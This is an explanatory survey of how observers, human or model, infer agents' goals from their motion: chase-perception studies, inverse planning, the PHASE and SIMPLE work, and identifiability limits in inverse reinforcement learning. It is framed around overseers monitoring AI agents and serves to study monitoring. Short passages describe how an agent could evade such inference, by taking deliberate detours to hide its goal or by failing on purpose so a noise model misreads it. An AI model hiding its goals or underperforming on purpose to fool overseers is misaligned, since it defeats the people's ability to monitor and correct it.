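*Speed Overestimation of the Moving Away Object* found that people overestimate the speed of an object that moves away from another as if reacting to it. This finding is about how fleeing looks, not whether people can detect it. As a possible explanation, the paper suggests that overestimating speed could be useful to an animal that has to react quickly to danger.

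Evasion may also be visible in only part of a recording. In the animations for *Shared and Individual Tuning Curves for Social Perception*, the prey fled only when the predator was within its field of view and closer than a set distance. Otherwise it wandered around the screen. The researchers added the wandering because they thought constant flight might be too obvious and let viewers judge from the prey alone, though the design doesn't show that they were right. While the predator stays away, a recording shows no evasion, even though the prey is programmed to flee when the predator comes close.

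## Recovering programmed goals: people and inverse planning models

In the experiments described so far, someone decided in advance that a scene would contain a chase, and a player or a script then produced it. In *Exploring the mental space of autonomous intentional agents*, Pantelis and Feldman (2010) instead wrote a small program for each of several triangular agents and let them interact on a screen for 15 seconds, without deciding in advance whether a chase would occur. Each agent accelerated towards or away from its nearest neighbour. The direction and strength of the acceleration depended on the neighbour's distance, with a separate random setting for each of six distance bands.

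These agents had reactions rather than goals, so answers could not be scored as right or wrong. The researchers asked students which agents behaved alike, and worked out from the answers which differences the students had noticed. The setting for reactions to a neighbour 10 to 17.5 body lengths away affected the students' answers most. Agents spent more time at three of the other distances, so the students were not just responding to what they saw most often.

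### Agents with hidden states

The same laboratory's next agents did have internal states to recover. *Perception of intentions and mental states in autonomous virtual agents* (Pantelis, Cholewiak and colleagues, 2011) describes a world in which triangular agents compete for food among obstacles. At every moment an agent's program is in one of four states: exploring, gathering food, attacking another agent or fleeing from one. Viewers see only the movement, but the program logs the state, so the ground truth is about as reliable as it can be. The main objection to the Berlin recordings, that people were acting for an audience, doesn't apply here.

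Each agent has a simulated eye with a limited field of view, as shown in *Perceiving intentions and goals within virtual worlds*, a project page from IGERT, the US graduate training programme to which several of the researchers belonged. An agent may therefore pass food because it hasn't seen it, and a viewer who sees the whole screen can mistake this for a lack of interest.

In IGERT's *Intentions in virtual environments*, viewers named the current state correctly 52% of the time, compared with 25% expected from guessing. Corrected for guessing, as with the wolf-and-sheep results, that is about 36%, or (0.52 − 0.25) / 0.75. The same correction gives 39% for the 1999 study with the animated ants and 70% for the selected Berlin recordings. The tasks differ in many other ways, but the comparison is consistent with the suspicion that payment and selection had made the Berlin motion unusually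 easy to interpret.

Some viewers made up their own categories instead of using the four labels. The changes of state they reported correlated with the actual changes in the programs. This is encouraging for an overseer who has no good list of possible goals, because a person can notice that an agent has just started doing something different without knowing what the new activity is.

### When observers share the same errors

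A later study of these agents, *Inferring the intentional states of autonomous virtual agents* (2014), found that viewers' answers correlated well both with the true states and with each other. It also compared the viewers with a statistical model. The model combines two kinds of evidence, how typical the agent's current action is of each state, and how likely each state is given the state the agent was probably in a moment ago. In symbols,

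P(state now | actions so far) ∝ P(current action | state now) × P(state now | earlier actions),

where ∝ means "is proportional to". An agent that was almost certainly fleeing a moment ago is probably still fleeing, so one ambiguous step does not overturn the judgement.

The researchers fitted this model to the agents' true states without using people's answers. Its output still matched people's answers better than it matched the true states.

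A made-up example shows how this can happen. Suppose that when an agent moves straight towards food, it is gathering in 80% of cases and exploring in the other 20%, where the food happens to lie ahead. Because the movement looks the same either way, the best answer is always "gathering". A good model and a good viewer both give that answer every time, so they always agree with each other but are right in only 80% of cases. They make the same errors because the traces lack the information needed to avoid them.

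Observers can therefore agree with each other more often than they are right. If an overseer checks a verdict with a colleague, or with a model trained on similar traces, and gets the same answer, this may only confirm that the trace looks that way to everyone. A second opinion helps to the extent that the two observers make mistakes on different cases.

In his thesis, *Using autonomous virtual agents to study the perception of intention*, Pantelis also asked whether some agents' goals are easier to infer than others'. He ran a simulated evolution in which agents that did well passed on their settings, and compared the resulting agents with others that had not evolved. Viewers thought the evolved agents were more intelligent and more like humans. They were also better at telling apart the goal states of the evolved agents than those of the others.

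Pantelis uses evolutionary success as a working measure of rationality, and reads the result as evidence that people expect agents to act rationally and interpret their actions on that assumption. Agents match this expectation when they seek food efficiently rather than blundering towards it.

This seems to conflict with Ji and colleagues' finding that the most successful wolves were the hardest to detect. But their viewers had to find one pursuer in a crowd, apparently by relying on closeness, and the mimicking wolf showed little of it. The evolved agents also gained nothing from being misunderstood. Whether competence makes a goal easier or harder to read may depend on whether the efficient way of reaching it looks the way an observer expects.

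### How inverse planning works

If people interpret behaviour by assuming that it is roughly rational, we can try to turn that assumption into a calculation. *Inverse planning* does this by inferring which goal would have led a roughly rational planner to the observed actions. *Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009) presents it as a precise version of Dennett's intentional stance.

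The calculation begins with a list of possible goals and a prior probability for each, which is how likely the goal is before the agent acts. An overseer's prior should reflect each goal's base rate.

Next comes a planner. For every goal on the list, it works out how good each available action would be for an agent with that goal. In a maze, the value of a step is minus the total cost of reaching the goal if the agent starts with that step. Real agents do not always choose the best action, so the model assigns probabilities:

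P(action | state, goal) ∝ exp(β × value).

The state is the current situation, such as where everyone is standing. The number β controls how reliably the agent picks good actions. Suppose an agent stands five steps from its goal in an open corridor, and waiting counts as one step. Reaching the goal then takes 5 steps in total if the agent first moves forward, 6 if it first waits and 7 if it first steps back.

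| First move | Total cost | β = 0 | β = 1 | β = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward | 5 | 33% | 67% | 87% |
| Wait | 6 | 33% | 24% | 12% |
| Back | 7 | 33% | 9% | 2% |

At β = 0 the agent moves at random, so its actions carry no information about its goal. When β is large, the agent almost always takes the best route to its goal, so a single step off the best route to a possible goal is strong evidence against that goal.

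Finally, Bayes' rule runs the planner in reverse. It multiplies the prior for each goal by the probability of every recorded action under that goal:

P(goal | trace) ∝ P(goal) × P(action 1 | state 1, goal) × P(action 2 | state 2, goal) × …

Dividing by the total over all goals on the list makes the probabilities add up to one. The method can also predict the agent's next action by working out what the agent would do under each goal and weighting the results by each goal's current probability.

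### A gap in the wall

Baker and colleagues tested how closely this calculation matches people's judgements. Sixteen participants watched a dot move through a simple maze. The researchers told them it was an intelligent alien heading for one of three marked places. Two of these were in the upper and lower right corners, and a wall rose from the bottom edge between them and the starting point. The animation paused at various moments, and participants rated how likely each destination was.

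While the dot climbed over the wall, it was on the shortest route to both corners, and people rated the two about equally likely to be its goal. One step past the wall, the dot turned towards one of the corners, and people were no longer uncertain.

In other versions, the wall had a gap in the middle. The dot took the same path over the top, but people rated the upper corner nearly twice as likely as the lower one. A dot heading for the lower corner could have avoided the climb by going through the gap. People were considering a route the dot had not taken, which a rule based only on the dot's movement can't do.

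The researchers compared four models by correlating each one's probabilities with people's ratings (a correlation of 1 would be a perfect match). In a second experiment, 16 other participants saw the whole path and judged what the goal had been at an earlier point.

| Model | Judging during the movement | Judging afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| One fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 |
| A goal that may change on the way | 0.97 | 0.95 |
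| A fixed goal with possible stops on the way | 0.93 | 0.58 |
| Whatever the last step moved towards | 0.96 | 0.91 |

The changing-goal model did best in both experiments. Its advantage over the last-step rule was statistically significant but small, and the last-step rule beat the fixed-goal planning model by a wide margin. The models agreed in most scenes. The last-step rule failed mainly where the latest step was consistent with two destinations and only the earlier part of the route distinguished them.

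When the dot went over the wall and then turned down to the lower corner, people judged that it had changed its goal, and the best model produced the same inference. A model that assigns a high probability to goal changes can explain almost any path this way, but it ignores most of the trace. The researchers built the last-step rule by taking the changing-goal model to the extreme where an agent may adopt a new goal after every move. An overseer who sees a surprising turn has to decide whether the agent changed its goal, made a mistake, or had a different goal all along, and the answer depends partly on how often the overseer expects each of these to happen.

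All the correlations in the table compare models with people. They support the idea that people reason somewhat like inverse planners, but they don't show how often people or the models would be right about agents with goals of their own.

### Goals that involve another agent

A destination in a maze stays where it is. In pursuit and evasion, what counts as a good move for one agent depends on where the other one goes. Baker, Goodman and Tenenbaum (2008), in *Theory-based Social Goal Inference*, handled this by defining goals in terms of the distance between two agents:

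reward for approaching = −α × distance

reward for avoiding = +α × distance.

Here α sets how much the agent cares about distance compared with the effort of moving. Distance is the length of the shortest walkable route, so two agents on opposite sides of a wall may be far apart. The planner adds up future rewards, minus costs. The model then applies Bayes' rule to every combination of the two agents' goals, because whether B's move makes sense may depend on A's goal.

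Looking ahead matters most for evasion. A cornered agent's only way out may lead past its pursuer, in which case its best move is to run towards the pursuer. A rule that equates evasion with growing distance would classify this move as an approach, but a model that plans ahead can identify it as evasion, because moving closer for a moment lets the agent escape.

Twenty participants watched pairs of dots in a small maze and judged whether each was approaching or avoiding the other, with "can't tell" as a third option. The researchers kept the paths of the two dots identical across three versions of the maze and moved only the gaps in the walls. When a dot moved towards the other despite an open exit behind it, participants were confident that it was approaching, presumably because a fleeing dot would have taken the exit. Without the exit, they were unsure. The planning model reproduced this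 change in judgments, but a rule based on whether the distance between the dots was growing or shrinking gave the same answers in all three versions.

The paper included two versions of the planner. In the first, each agent assumes the other wanders randomly, while in the second, each agent uses the other's goal to anticipate what it will do. The two versions made similar predictions for these scenes, so the experiment doesn't show which is closer to how people think.

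Helping and hindering add a further layer, because the helper's goal refers to the other agent's *goal* and not just to its position. In 2009, Ullman, Baker and colleagues, in *Help or Hinder*, wrote the helper's reward as

ρ × (the other agent's expected reward) − cost of the helper's own action.

If ρ is positive, the agent gains when the other gets what it wants, so it will make some effort to help. If ρ is negative, it gains when the other fails. An agent with no social goal acts only for its own rewards, although it may benefit others by accident, as the coding agent did when it repaired a library because its own tests were failing.

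This definition captures cooperation as a goal better than any description of movement could. In the animations, a large agent could push a small one towards a flower, move a boulder out of its path, or step aside. These actions look completely different, and stepping aside even increases the distance between the agents. They all count as helping because each makes it easier for the small agent to reach its goal. If that goal were the tree instead, the same helper would act differently.

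The overseer may not know what the small agent wants, so the model infers both agents' goals together. In one of the 24 scenarios, the large agent first wanders across both the flower and the tree, so it could want either object or have a social goal. Hindering becomes the better explanation only when the large agent then moves down and blocks the small agent's way.

Twenty adults judged 96 clips cut from these scenarios. The planning model's probabilities correlated 0.83 with their judgements, compared with 0.77 for a model that used ten visual cues such as distance and change in distance. This lead is modest, but the cue model had an advantage because the researchers had fitted it to the participants' answers. The planning model did well on the large agent's social goals, with correlations of 0.86 for helping and 0.81 for hindering.

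### B follows A, in numbers

To apply the method to the two agents on the floor plan, suppose an overseer considers four explanations for B's movements: B is chasing A, escorting A, heading for the same destination as A, or moving at random. To keep the arithmetic simple, we assume all four are equally likely at the start.

B takes five steps towards A. If B is chasing, each such step has a probability of 0.8, which allows for some clumsiness. The probability is also 0.8 if B is escorting A, or if both are heading for the same door and A happens to be in between. Under random motion it is 0.25. Each step is therefore 0.8 / 0.25 = 3.2 times as likely under a directed explanation as under the random one, and for five steps the ratio is

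3.2⁵ ≈ 336.

The trace favours directed over random movement by 336 to 1. But the three directed explanations assign the same probability to every step, so they are still equally likely, and fifty more steps of the same kind wouldn't change that.

Then A turns into a side aisle, and soon turns again. B follows both times. Under "chase", the probability that B follows is still 0.8 at each turn. Under "shared destination", it is only 0.1, because the door is still straight ahead. Together, the two turns favour chasing over a shared destination by 8 × 8 = 64 to 1. An escort would also follow with probability 0.8 at each turn.

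| Explanation | At the start | After five steps | After two turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chase | 25% | 33.3% | 49.6% |
| Escort | 25% | 33.3% | 49.6% |
| Shared destination | 25% | 33.3% | 0.8% |
| Random motion | 25% | 0.1% | 0.01% |

The two well-chosen moments provided evidence that no number of straight steps could, but they did not help distinguish chasing from escorting, so the overseer's relative odds for those two stay the same. Suppose that in this building 1% of such pairs are chases, 9% are escorts and 90% are heading for the same place. After the same seven observations, the probability of a chase is about 9% and that of an escort is about 79%. The ratio between them is still 1 to 9 because it depends entirely on the base rates.

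To tell a chaser from an escort, the overseer needs to see B in a situation where the two would act differently, such as when B catches up with A. A chaser might close the last gap with probability 0.8, and an escort, which keeps some distance from A, with probability 0.1. Seeing B close the gap would then favour a chase by 8 to 1, but the overseer would get this evidence only once B had reached A.

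The strength of the evidence for a goal also depends on which goalless behaviour the overseer compares it with. The ratio of 336 to 1 assumes that a randomly moving agent picks a new direction at every step, but many things don't move that way. A cleaning robot might set off in an arbitrary direction and keep going. If its first step has a probability of 0.25 and each of the next four continues in the same direction with probability 0.9, the whole sequence has a probability of about 0.16. Under "chase" it is about 0.33, so the ratio drops to about 2 to 1, although B's trace is the same.

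### Two agents in a world with physics

The mazes in these experiments leave out most of the physical constraints agents face, such as weight, collisions and limited strength. Ying, Huang and colleagues (2026) added these in *Grounding Social Perception in Intuitive Physics*. Their dataset, PHASE, contains 500 simulated animations in the style of Heider and Simmel's film. Two trapezoids that differ in size and strength move around a space with walls, movable discs and a coloured landmark in each corner. Each trapezoid sees only part of the scene.

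Every agent has one of 36 programmed goals, such as getting the blue disc to the red landmark, keeping it away from that landmark, or reaching the other agent. The researchers sort the scenes into four types. In collaborative scenes the two agents share a goal, and in independent scenes their goals do not conflict. In competing scenes they want the same object in different places. In opposing scenes one agent tries to stop the other from succeeding, for example by running away when the other wants to reach it. Collaborative scenes count as friendly, independent ones as neutral, and competing and opposing ones as adversarial.

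Two hundred people judged the 100 test scenes, with 20 judging each scene. They chose the right goal 78% of the time and the right relation (friendly, neutral or adversarial) 89% of the time. Random guessing would give about 3% and 33%, respectively. They also agreed closely with each other.

These results are much better than the 52% for the food-gathering agents, and they don't come from motion performed for an audience. In a separate check, three people played the agents, with instructions to achieve their assigned goals. The most common answer among viewers was right for 96.5% of the goals in these recordings, and for 97% in matching PHASE animations. Pooling opinions seems to work here, which suggests that individual viewers made different mistakes. The setting makes the goals much easier to infer, though. The landmarks mark the possible destinations, and viewers choose from a list that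 contains the true goal. The human players' sessions also continued until both had succeeded or time ran out, whereas an overseer would usually want to know the goal before the agent has achieved it.

The researchers' model, SIMPLE, is an inverse planner with a physics engine. It begins with a guess about both agents' goals, how each feels about the other's success, and how strong each one is. A planner and the physics engine then simulate the entire scene under that guess. The closer the simulated paths come to the recorded ones, the more probable the guess:

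P(recorded paths | guess) = exp(−β × total distance between recorded and simulated positions).

SIMPLE can't try every possible guess because there are far too many. It starts with 15 that look promising based on the movement, finds stretches where a simulation goes wrong, and uses them to propose better guesses. After six rounds, it adds up the probabilities of the remaining guesses for each goal.

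Strength matters because an agent that leaves a disc alone may not want it, or may be too weak to move it. The researchers also tested a planner without physics, which represents only facts such as "the agent is touching the disc" or "the disc is on the landmark". In independent scenes, it was good at recognising that the two agents were acting independently, but it identified only 35% of their goals.

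SIMPLE was the most accurate of the models. Its accuracy on relations did not differ significantly from people's in any type of scene. On goals, it was clearly less accurate than people only in competing scenes, where it scored 59% (with a wide 95% interval of 41% to 77%) and people scored 76%. It often misclassified competing agents as opposing or independent. In one scene, each agent wants the blue disc at a different landmark, and the green agent eventually steals it. SIMPLE identified the red agent's goal correctly but inferred that the green agent mainly wanted to keep the disc away from red's landmark.

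SIMPLE misclassified a rival as a saboteur. It still identified the relation in 91% of competing scenes because both count as adversarial. Whether the difference matters depends on what the overseer plans to do. For example, giving the green agent its own disc would satisfy a rival but not stop a saboteur.

SocialGNN, a different kind of model, failed in a more worrying way. It is a graph neural network, which represents each moment as a graph of agents, objects and the contacts between them, and learns from labelled examples which graphs go with which relation. It got the relation wrong in every competing scene, often mistaking competition for collaboration. In many of these scenes, the agents are in a tug-of-war, both holding the same disc and moving with it. At each moment, they look much like two agents carrying a disc together. SIMPLE can detect the conflict because it simulates what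 would happen if both were pulling towards the same landmark, and the jerky recorded motion doesn't match that simulation.

Ying and colleagues also tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general-purpose Google model that accepts video. They described the world's rules, listed all 36 goals and asked for probabilities. Its accuracy in competing scenes was low, and its answers matched people's much less closely than SIMPLE's did, with correlations below 0.6 compared with about 0.8. Unlike SocialGNN, Gemini had no training on these animations. The result is weak evidence about what newer models can do, because the researchers tested a 2025 model with a single prompt.

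SIMPLE's accuracy requires a lot of computation. Fifteen guesses over six rounds mean about 90 simulations of a scene for one pair of agents. A thousand agents form 499,500 pairs, which would require about 45 million simulations, each involving its own planning. The researchers suggest training a fast network to imitate the slow calculation. It might be more practical for an overseer to run the full model only on pairs that a faster check has already flagged, although the full model would then never examine the pairs that check missed.

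### Assumptions built into the models

Inverse planning works only if the overseer knows what else the agent could have done. The dot's climb over the wall was evidence that it was heading for the upper corner because both the viewer and the dot could see the gap. If something visible to the dot but not to the viewer had blocked the gap, the same inference would have been wrong. In the cover story for Baker and colleagues' 2008 experiment, the aliens could see past walls and knew the entire maze. SIMPLE relaxes this assumption by simulating what each agent has seen, but it still needs the correct map and laws of motion.

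Software rarely comes with such a map. Suppose B, the agent that opens every file a minute after A saves it, could instead have fetched all of A's files at once from an archive at the end of the day. An agent that merely wanted copies would probably have waited for the archive, so opening each file promptly is some evidence that B is checking A's work. Without an archive, the behaviour fits both explanations equally well. The archive corresponds to the gap in the wall, and an overseer who doesn't know about the archive cannot draw the inference.

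Chen, Thomas and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse planning of social interactions in relationships*, point out that standard tests avoid this problem by supplying the possible actions and their costs. They tried using language models to supply these instead. Given a short story, such as two people sharing one burrito at a food truck, one component lists what the pair might have done instead. Another scores each option for how well it satisfies the pair's wishes, how much effort it takes and how much personal closeness it involves. An inverse planner then uses these scores to infer the pair's wishes, surroundings and relationship. In six experiments with 1,554 participants, the model captured the conclusions that people drew about these. The approach could in principle supply alternatives for software agents too. But the study compared the model with readers' judgements of everyday stories,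 and a list that seems sensible to readers may still omit an alternative that a particular agent had.

The models also assume that agents are roughly rational and that the overseer knows how rational they are. Suppose B is chasing A but steps towards A with a probability of only 0.4 instead of 0.8. Five steps towards A then favour a chase over random motion by about 10 to 1 rather than 336 to 1. An overseer who assumed 0.8 would be too confident of a chase after those five steps, and would count B's frequent wrong steps too heavily against one.

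A deliberate detour can push the model's inference towards one particular wrong goal, which noise does not do. A dot heading for the lower corner can hide its goal by going over the wall, and the model will assign a higher probability to the upper corner because it assumes that agents move efficiently. None of these experiments included agents that chose their route with an observer in mind. Adding "reach the goal without revealing it" to the list of goals would make a detour compatible with both corners again.

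The list of possible goals is the most important assumption. Bayes' rule divides all the probability among the goals the overseer has listed, so an unlisted goal gets none, whatever the agent does. In the example with A and B, suppose the overseer had forgotten about escorts. After the two turns, the model would give about 98% probability to a chase, 1.5% to a shared destination and almost nothing to random motion. If B is an escort, the model gives 98% probability to the wrong answer, and nothing in its output shows that a goal is missing. People in the Berlin experiment were in a similar position when they had six labels and no "none of these" option.

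An overseer can guard against this by adding more goals, but doing so tends to replace a confident error with a tie between goals, as adding "escort" did. For some sets of goals, more data of the same kind provably cannot break the tie.

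## Why one trace fits several goals

Machine-learning researchers have studied ties like the one between "chase" and "escort" by asking which of all possible goals would fit, rather than comparing a fixed list of goals. They represent a goal as a *reward function*, which assigns a number to every step an agent might take. *Inverse reinforcement learning* starts from the agent's policy (its rule for choosing actions) and looks for reward functions that the policy would maximise.

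Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out the full set of rewards for which a given policy is optimal. That set always includes a reward of zero everywhere. If B gets nothing whatever it does, then chasing A, escorting A and standing still are all optimal, because no other behaviour would earn more. Watching B for longer doesn't rule out the zero reward, which would fit even if the overseer already knew what B would do in every situation.

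Early algorithms avoided such empty answers by picking the reward under which the observed policy beats the alternatives by the widest margin. This rule is sensible, but the researchers chose it rather than learning it from the agent.

### Rewards that differ only on paper

Some rewards look different but lead to the same behaviour. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, gave a recipe for making them. Choose any function Φ, called a potential, that assigns a number to each state. Then add to the reward for every step

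γ × Φ(next state) − Φ(current state).

Here γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much future rewards count. A reward k steps away is multiplied by γᵏ. Adding these terms is called *reward shaping*, and it leaves the optimal policies unchanged.

Suppose B can be far from A, near A, or touching A, which ends the chase. At each step B can move one state closer or wait, and from "near" it can also step back. Let γ be 0.9. Under the first reward, B gets 10 for catching A and nothing otherwise. Let Φ be 10 when B is near and 0 in the other two states.

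| Step | First reward | Added term | Second reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Far, waits | 0 | 0 − 0 | 0 |
| Far to near | 0 | 9 − 0 | 9 |
| Near, waits | 0 | 9 − 10 | −1 |
| Near to far | 0 | 0 − 10 | −10 |
| Near to touching | 10 | 0 − 10 | 0 |

B behaves the same way under both rewards, even though the second seems to describe an agent that likes approaching A and has no interest in catching it. From "near", catching A at once is worth 10 under the first reward and 0 under the second. Waiting one step and then catching A is worth 9 and −1 respectively, and stepping back and starting again is worth 8.1 and −1.9. Every option is worth 10 less under the second reward, so their order stays the same. The difference is constant because, along any route, the potential B gains on entering a state cancels what it loses on leaving, and only the potential of the starting state remains.

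An overseer can ignore this ambiguity as long as nobody reads a single row of the table as B's goal. The cancellation works in any building, so the two rewards are better seen as two descriptions of one goal.

Multiplying all rewards by the same positive number leaves the best policy unchanged too. But *Policy invariance under reward transformations* also proves that any other change may alter the best policy, unless one knows more about the environment. Suppose B received a reward of 9 each time it approached A and 10 for catching A, with no penalty for stepping back. Its best policy would be to go back and forth forever, collecting 9 each time. An overseer could see that difference in the trace.

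### What matters depends on the use

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) gives a general test for whether this ambiguity matters. Several rewards may fit even unlimited data of a given kind. If they all lead to the same result in the intended use, the ambiguity is harmless for that use.

By this test, an agent that makes occasional mistakes can reveal more than a perfect one. If B always takes the best action, the overseer learns which action is best but not by how much. Under the noisy-choice formula from the inverse planning models, B takes worse actions less often, so the frequency of each mistake shows how much worse it is than the best action. Skalse and colleagues proved that when the overseer knows how noisy the agent is, its policy leaves only two kinds of ambiguity. One is shaping, and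 the other, which can be serious, concerns actions with random outcomes.

Suppose B can ask a dispatcher for work, and the dispatcher sends it with equal probability to A's side or to an empty room. B always asks, although it could get a certain reward of 1 by staying put. B may get a reward of 10 for being at A's side and nothing for being in the empty room, or the reverse. Asking yields 5 on average in both cases, so B's actions in this setup cannot show which reward it has. If the dispatcher starts sending everyone to A's side, B will keep asking under the first reward and stop under the second.

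Skalse and colleagues proved more generally that if an action's possible outcomes have different probabilities in a new environment, a reward that fits the old behaviour perfectly can give that action any expected value there. The result applies to rewards that depend on where a step leads, including goals such as ending up beside A. It rules out a guarantee that covers every change of environment, though bounds on behaviour may still be possible under further assumptions.

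A perfect agent may also never visit some states, and its trace then puts only weak limits on the rewards there. B's trace has this gap until B reaches A, which is when a chaser and an escort would act differently.

### The chaser and its mirror image

All of this assumes that the overseer knows how the agent plans. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) drops that assumption. The paper is about machines that learn what people want, but its argument applies to any agent.

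Their first premise is that behaviour results from a reward R and a *planner* p, which turns the reward into a policy π:

p(R) = π.

The planner contains everything about how well or badly the agent pursues its reward, including its biases. An overseer sees neither p nor R.

Even if the overseer knows the agent's policy π perfectly, any pair of planner and reward that produces π is still a possible explanation. Every reward belongs to such a pair, because one possible planner ignores the reward and outputs π. So without assumptions about the planner, the agent's behaviour can't rule out any reward.

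Most of these pairs of goal and planner are contrived, but one is as simple as the true pair. Suppose B values a step towards A at +1, waiting at 0 and a step away at −1, and always picks the action with the highest value. B then moves towards A. If the values are reversed and B always picks the action with the lowest value, it still moves towards A. The first B wants to catch A and plans perfectly, while the second wants to get away from A and always picks its worst option. They act alike in every building, so observing B in a new one does not show which goal it has.

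Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that writes out the planner and the reward. By this measure, the perverse pair is about as simple as the original, since its program needs only two extra minus signs, so simplicity gives little reason to reject it.

Other absurd pairs do well by the same measure. One combines the planner that ignores its reward with a reward of zero. Another combines a planner that chooses the action with the highest immediate reward with a reward of 1 for doing whatever π does and 0 for anything else. A short program can build either pair from π. No fitting pair can be much shorter than π, because running its planner on its reward produces π. The absurd pairs are therefore close to the shortest possible.

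The last premise is that a realistic pair is longer, because it has to describe the agent's biases in detail. One of Armstrong and Mindermann's examples is an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods. A full account of the planner would have to specify how strong this bias is and why it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. They argue for the premise but present it as a conjecture.

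This is the weakest step. The shortest description of π may be the planner and reward that produced it. In that case the absurd pairs contain the realistic pair and cannot be much shorter. This is quite plausible for a warehouse robot, whose program may consist of a route planner and a destination. But it only removes the advantage of the absurd pairs. The true pair would be only a couple of symbols shorter than its mirror image, and switching programming languages can change the lengths by more than that.

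One could also add two cancelling minus signs to a physics theory, and no physicist would worry, because both versions make the same predictions. An overseer who only wants to predict B needn't worry either. *preferences as an instinctive stance* explains that Dennett's intentional stance serves to predict a system, whereas Armstrong and Mindermann want to know someone's preferences in order to satisfy them. For that purpose, confusing a reward with its opposite is about the worst error possible.

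An overseer has the same problem if the planner may change. If a developer gives B a better planner and keeps its reward, the chaser becomes a better chaser and the perverse agent runs away. Perfectly perverse agents are hardly a practical concern, but milder cases are. Suppose B loses A at every corner. B could be an escort that is content to stay back, or a chaser that plans badly. After an upgrade, only the chaser would start catching A. AI agents get such upgrades whenever a company replaces the language model inside them.

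### What an assumption about the planner costs

People often agree when they judge each other's preferences and mistakes. Since the argument applies to human observers too, Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions they did not learn from observation alone. They call these *normative assumptions*, meaning beliefs about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational. An overseer who makes even the modest assumption that B takes better actions more often than worse ones can immediately rule out the perverse agent.

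AIhub's *understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning* (2023) notes that the three standard models of behaviour all in effect assume that the agent is noisily optimal, which is wrong in most real situations. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, examined exactly which errors each model can tolerate before the inference fails.

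The model that assumes a perfect agent tolerates no error. The noisy-choice model still finds a reward with the right optimal policies as long as the agent takes the best action most often and every other action sometimes. But an overseer may also need to know how B ranks its other options, for example because someone is about to block its favourite route. To recover the full ranking, the noisy-choice model can be wrong only about the value of the reliability number β.

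All three models need the correct discount factor and a correct account of where actions lead. In the three-state example, the two rewards produced the same behaviour when the discount factor γ was 0.9. If γ is really 0, B considers only its next step. Moving and waiting in "far" both earn nothing under the first reward, so B has no reason to leave, but under the second reward it earns 9 by moving.

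These results are strict because they require the inferred reward to produce exactly the right optimal policies or ranking. Skalse and Abate expected a nearly correct discount factor to give nearly correct policies. They later studied small errors more generally in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024). They measured how far the inferred reward is from the true one, and concluded that a very mild error in the model of behaviour can lead to a very large error in the reward.

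Assumptions about rationality are riskier when the agent is an AI. People can judge each other by relying on similar needs and similar mistakes. Someone who opened the same file forty times would probably be looking for something in it, but a software agent might do so because it keeps no memory of the earlier readings. An overseer who judged the agent like a person would mistake a defect in its planner for a goal. The noisy-choice model also assumes that every lapse is an accident, so it would give wrong results for an agent that sometimes fails on purpose.

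Overseers of AI have one advantage, because developers can often run copies of an agent under many conditions and measure how it plans. But they need tasks on which they already know the agent's goal, and they have to assume that it plans the same way elsewhere.

### Two agents that maintain a library

With several agents, the best action for one depends on what the others do. Researchers therefore usually assume that the agents play a *Nash equilibrium*, in which no agent could do better by changing only its own policy. They then ask which payoffs would make the observed play an equilibrium. The empty answer works here too, because payoffs of zero fit any equilibrium, as *Optimal Rates for Feasible Payoff Set Estimation in Games* (2026) points out.

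Ordinary payoffs can also leave open the most important question about cooperation. Suppose two coding agents, A and B, each choose every round whether to maintain a shared library or work alone. The table lists A's payoff first and B's second.

| | B maintains | B works alone |
|---|---|---|
| A maintains | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| A works alone | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

In a thousand recorded rounds, A and B both maintain the library. A selfish B would do this because, as long as A maintains, it gets 3 instead of 2. If B cared only about A's payoff, it would also maintain, since A then gets 3 instead of 0. The two kinds of B would act differently if they expected A to work alone. The selfish B would then work alone too, to get 1 instead of 0, while the B that cares about A's payoff would keep maintaining, because that gives A 2 instead of 1.

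Between these extremes, B might add to its own payoff ρ times A's payoff. It prefers to maintain alongside A if

3 + 3ρ > 2 + 0ρ,

which means that ρ is greater than −1/3. The thousand rounds therefore exclude a strongly spiteful B and nothing else. If A works alone, B keeps maintaining only if 2ρ is greater than 1 + ρ, so ρ has to exceed 1. Even this second situation would not separate a purely selfish B from one that cares half as much about A as about itself.

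Here the overseer knew the payoffs in the table. Freihaut and Ramponi (2024), in *On Feasible Rewards in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, considered what happens when the observer doesn't. In their example, two hunters can each go for a stag, which takes both of them to catch, or for a hare. An observer sees both go for the stag. This shows only that, for each hunter, stag is at least as good as hare when the other hunts stag. The remaining payoffs could be anything. They could be such that each hunter would go for the stag even if the other hunted hare, or such that one hunting stag while the other hunts hare is also an equilibrium.

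Prediction is harder when a game has more than one equilibrium, because even an overseer who knows the right payoffs may not know which one the agents will settle on in another setting. The equilibria can also differ greatly in value to the players, whereas a single agent's optimal policies are all worth the same to it.

### When mistakes reveal payoffs

As with single agents, noise in the players' choices helps the observer. In a *quantal response equilibrium*, each player favors the options that are better given how the others play, but doesn't always pick the best one. Freihaut and Ramponi worked through a case in which one hunter goes for the stag 78% of the time and the other 89%. The observer knows how noisy each hunter is and that both have the same payoffs, and can therefore infer two differences. When the partner hunts the stag, joining in is worth about 3 more than taking a hare.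 When the partner takes a hare, doing the same is worth about 1 more than hunting the stag alone. These differences don't determine the payoffs themselves, but they rule out both of the strange sets above.

This depends on the hunters having the same payoffs. Otherwise each hunter provides one frequency, which is not enough to determine two unknown differences. The problem arises because a player's reward depends on everyone's actions, while its policy covers only its own. Its choices therefore reveal each action's average value over the other players' behaviour.

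Freihaut and Ramponi show that stronger assumptions can fix the reward up to a constant. For example, it is enough to assume that the players are strict opponents and that each reward is the sum of one part that depends on the player's own action and another that depends on the opponent's. The second assumption is a serious limitation for an overseer, because it means that the benefit of going left can't depend on whether the other agent also goes left at that moment, which is often what matters in a chase.

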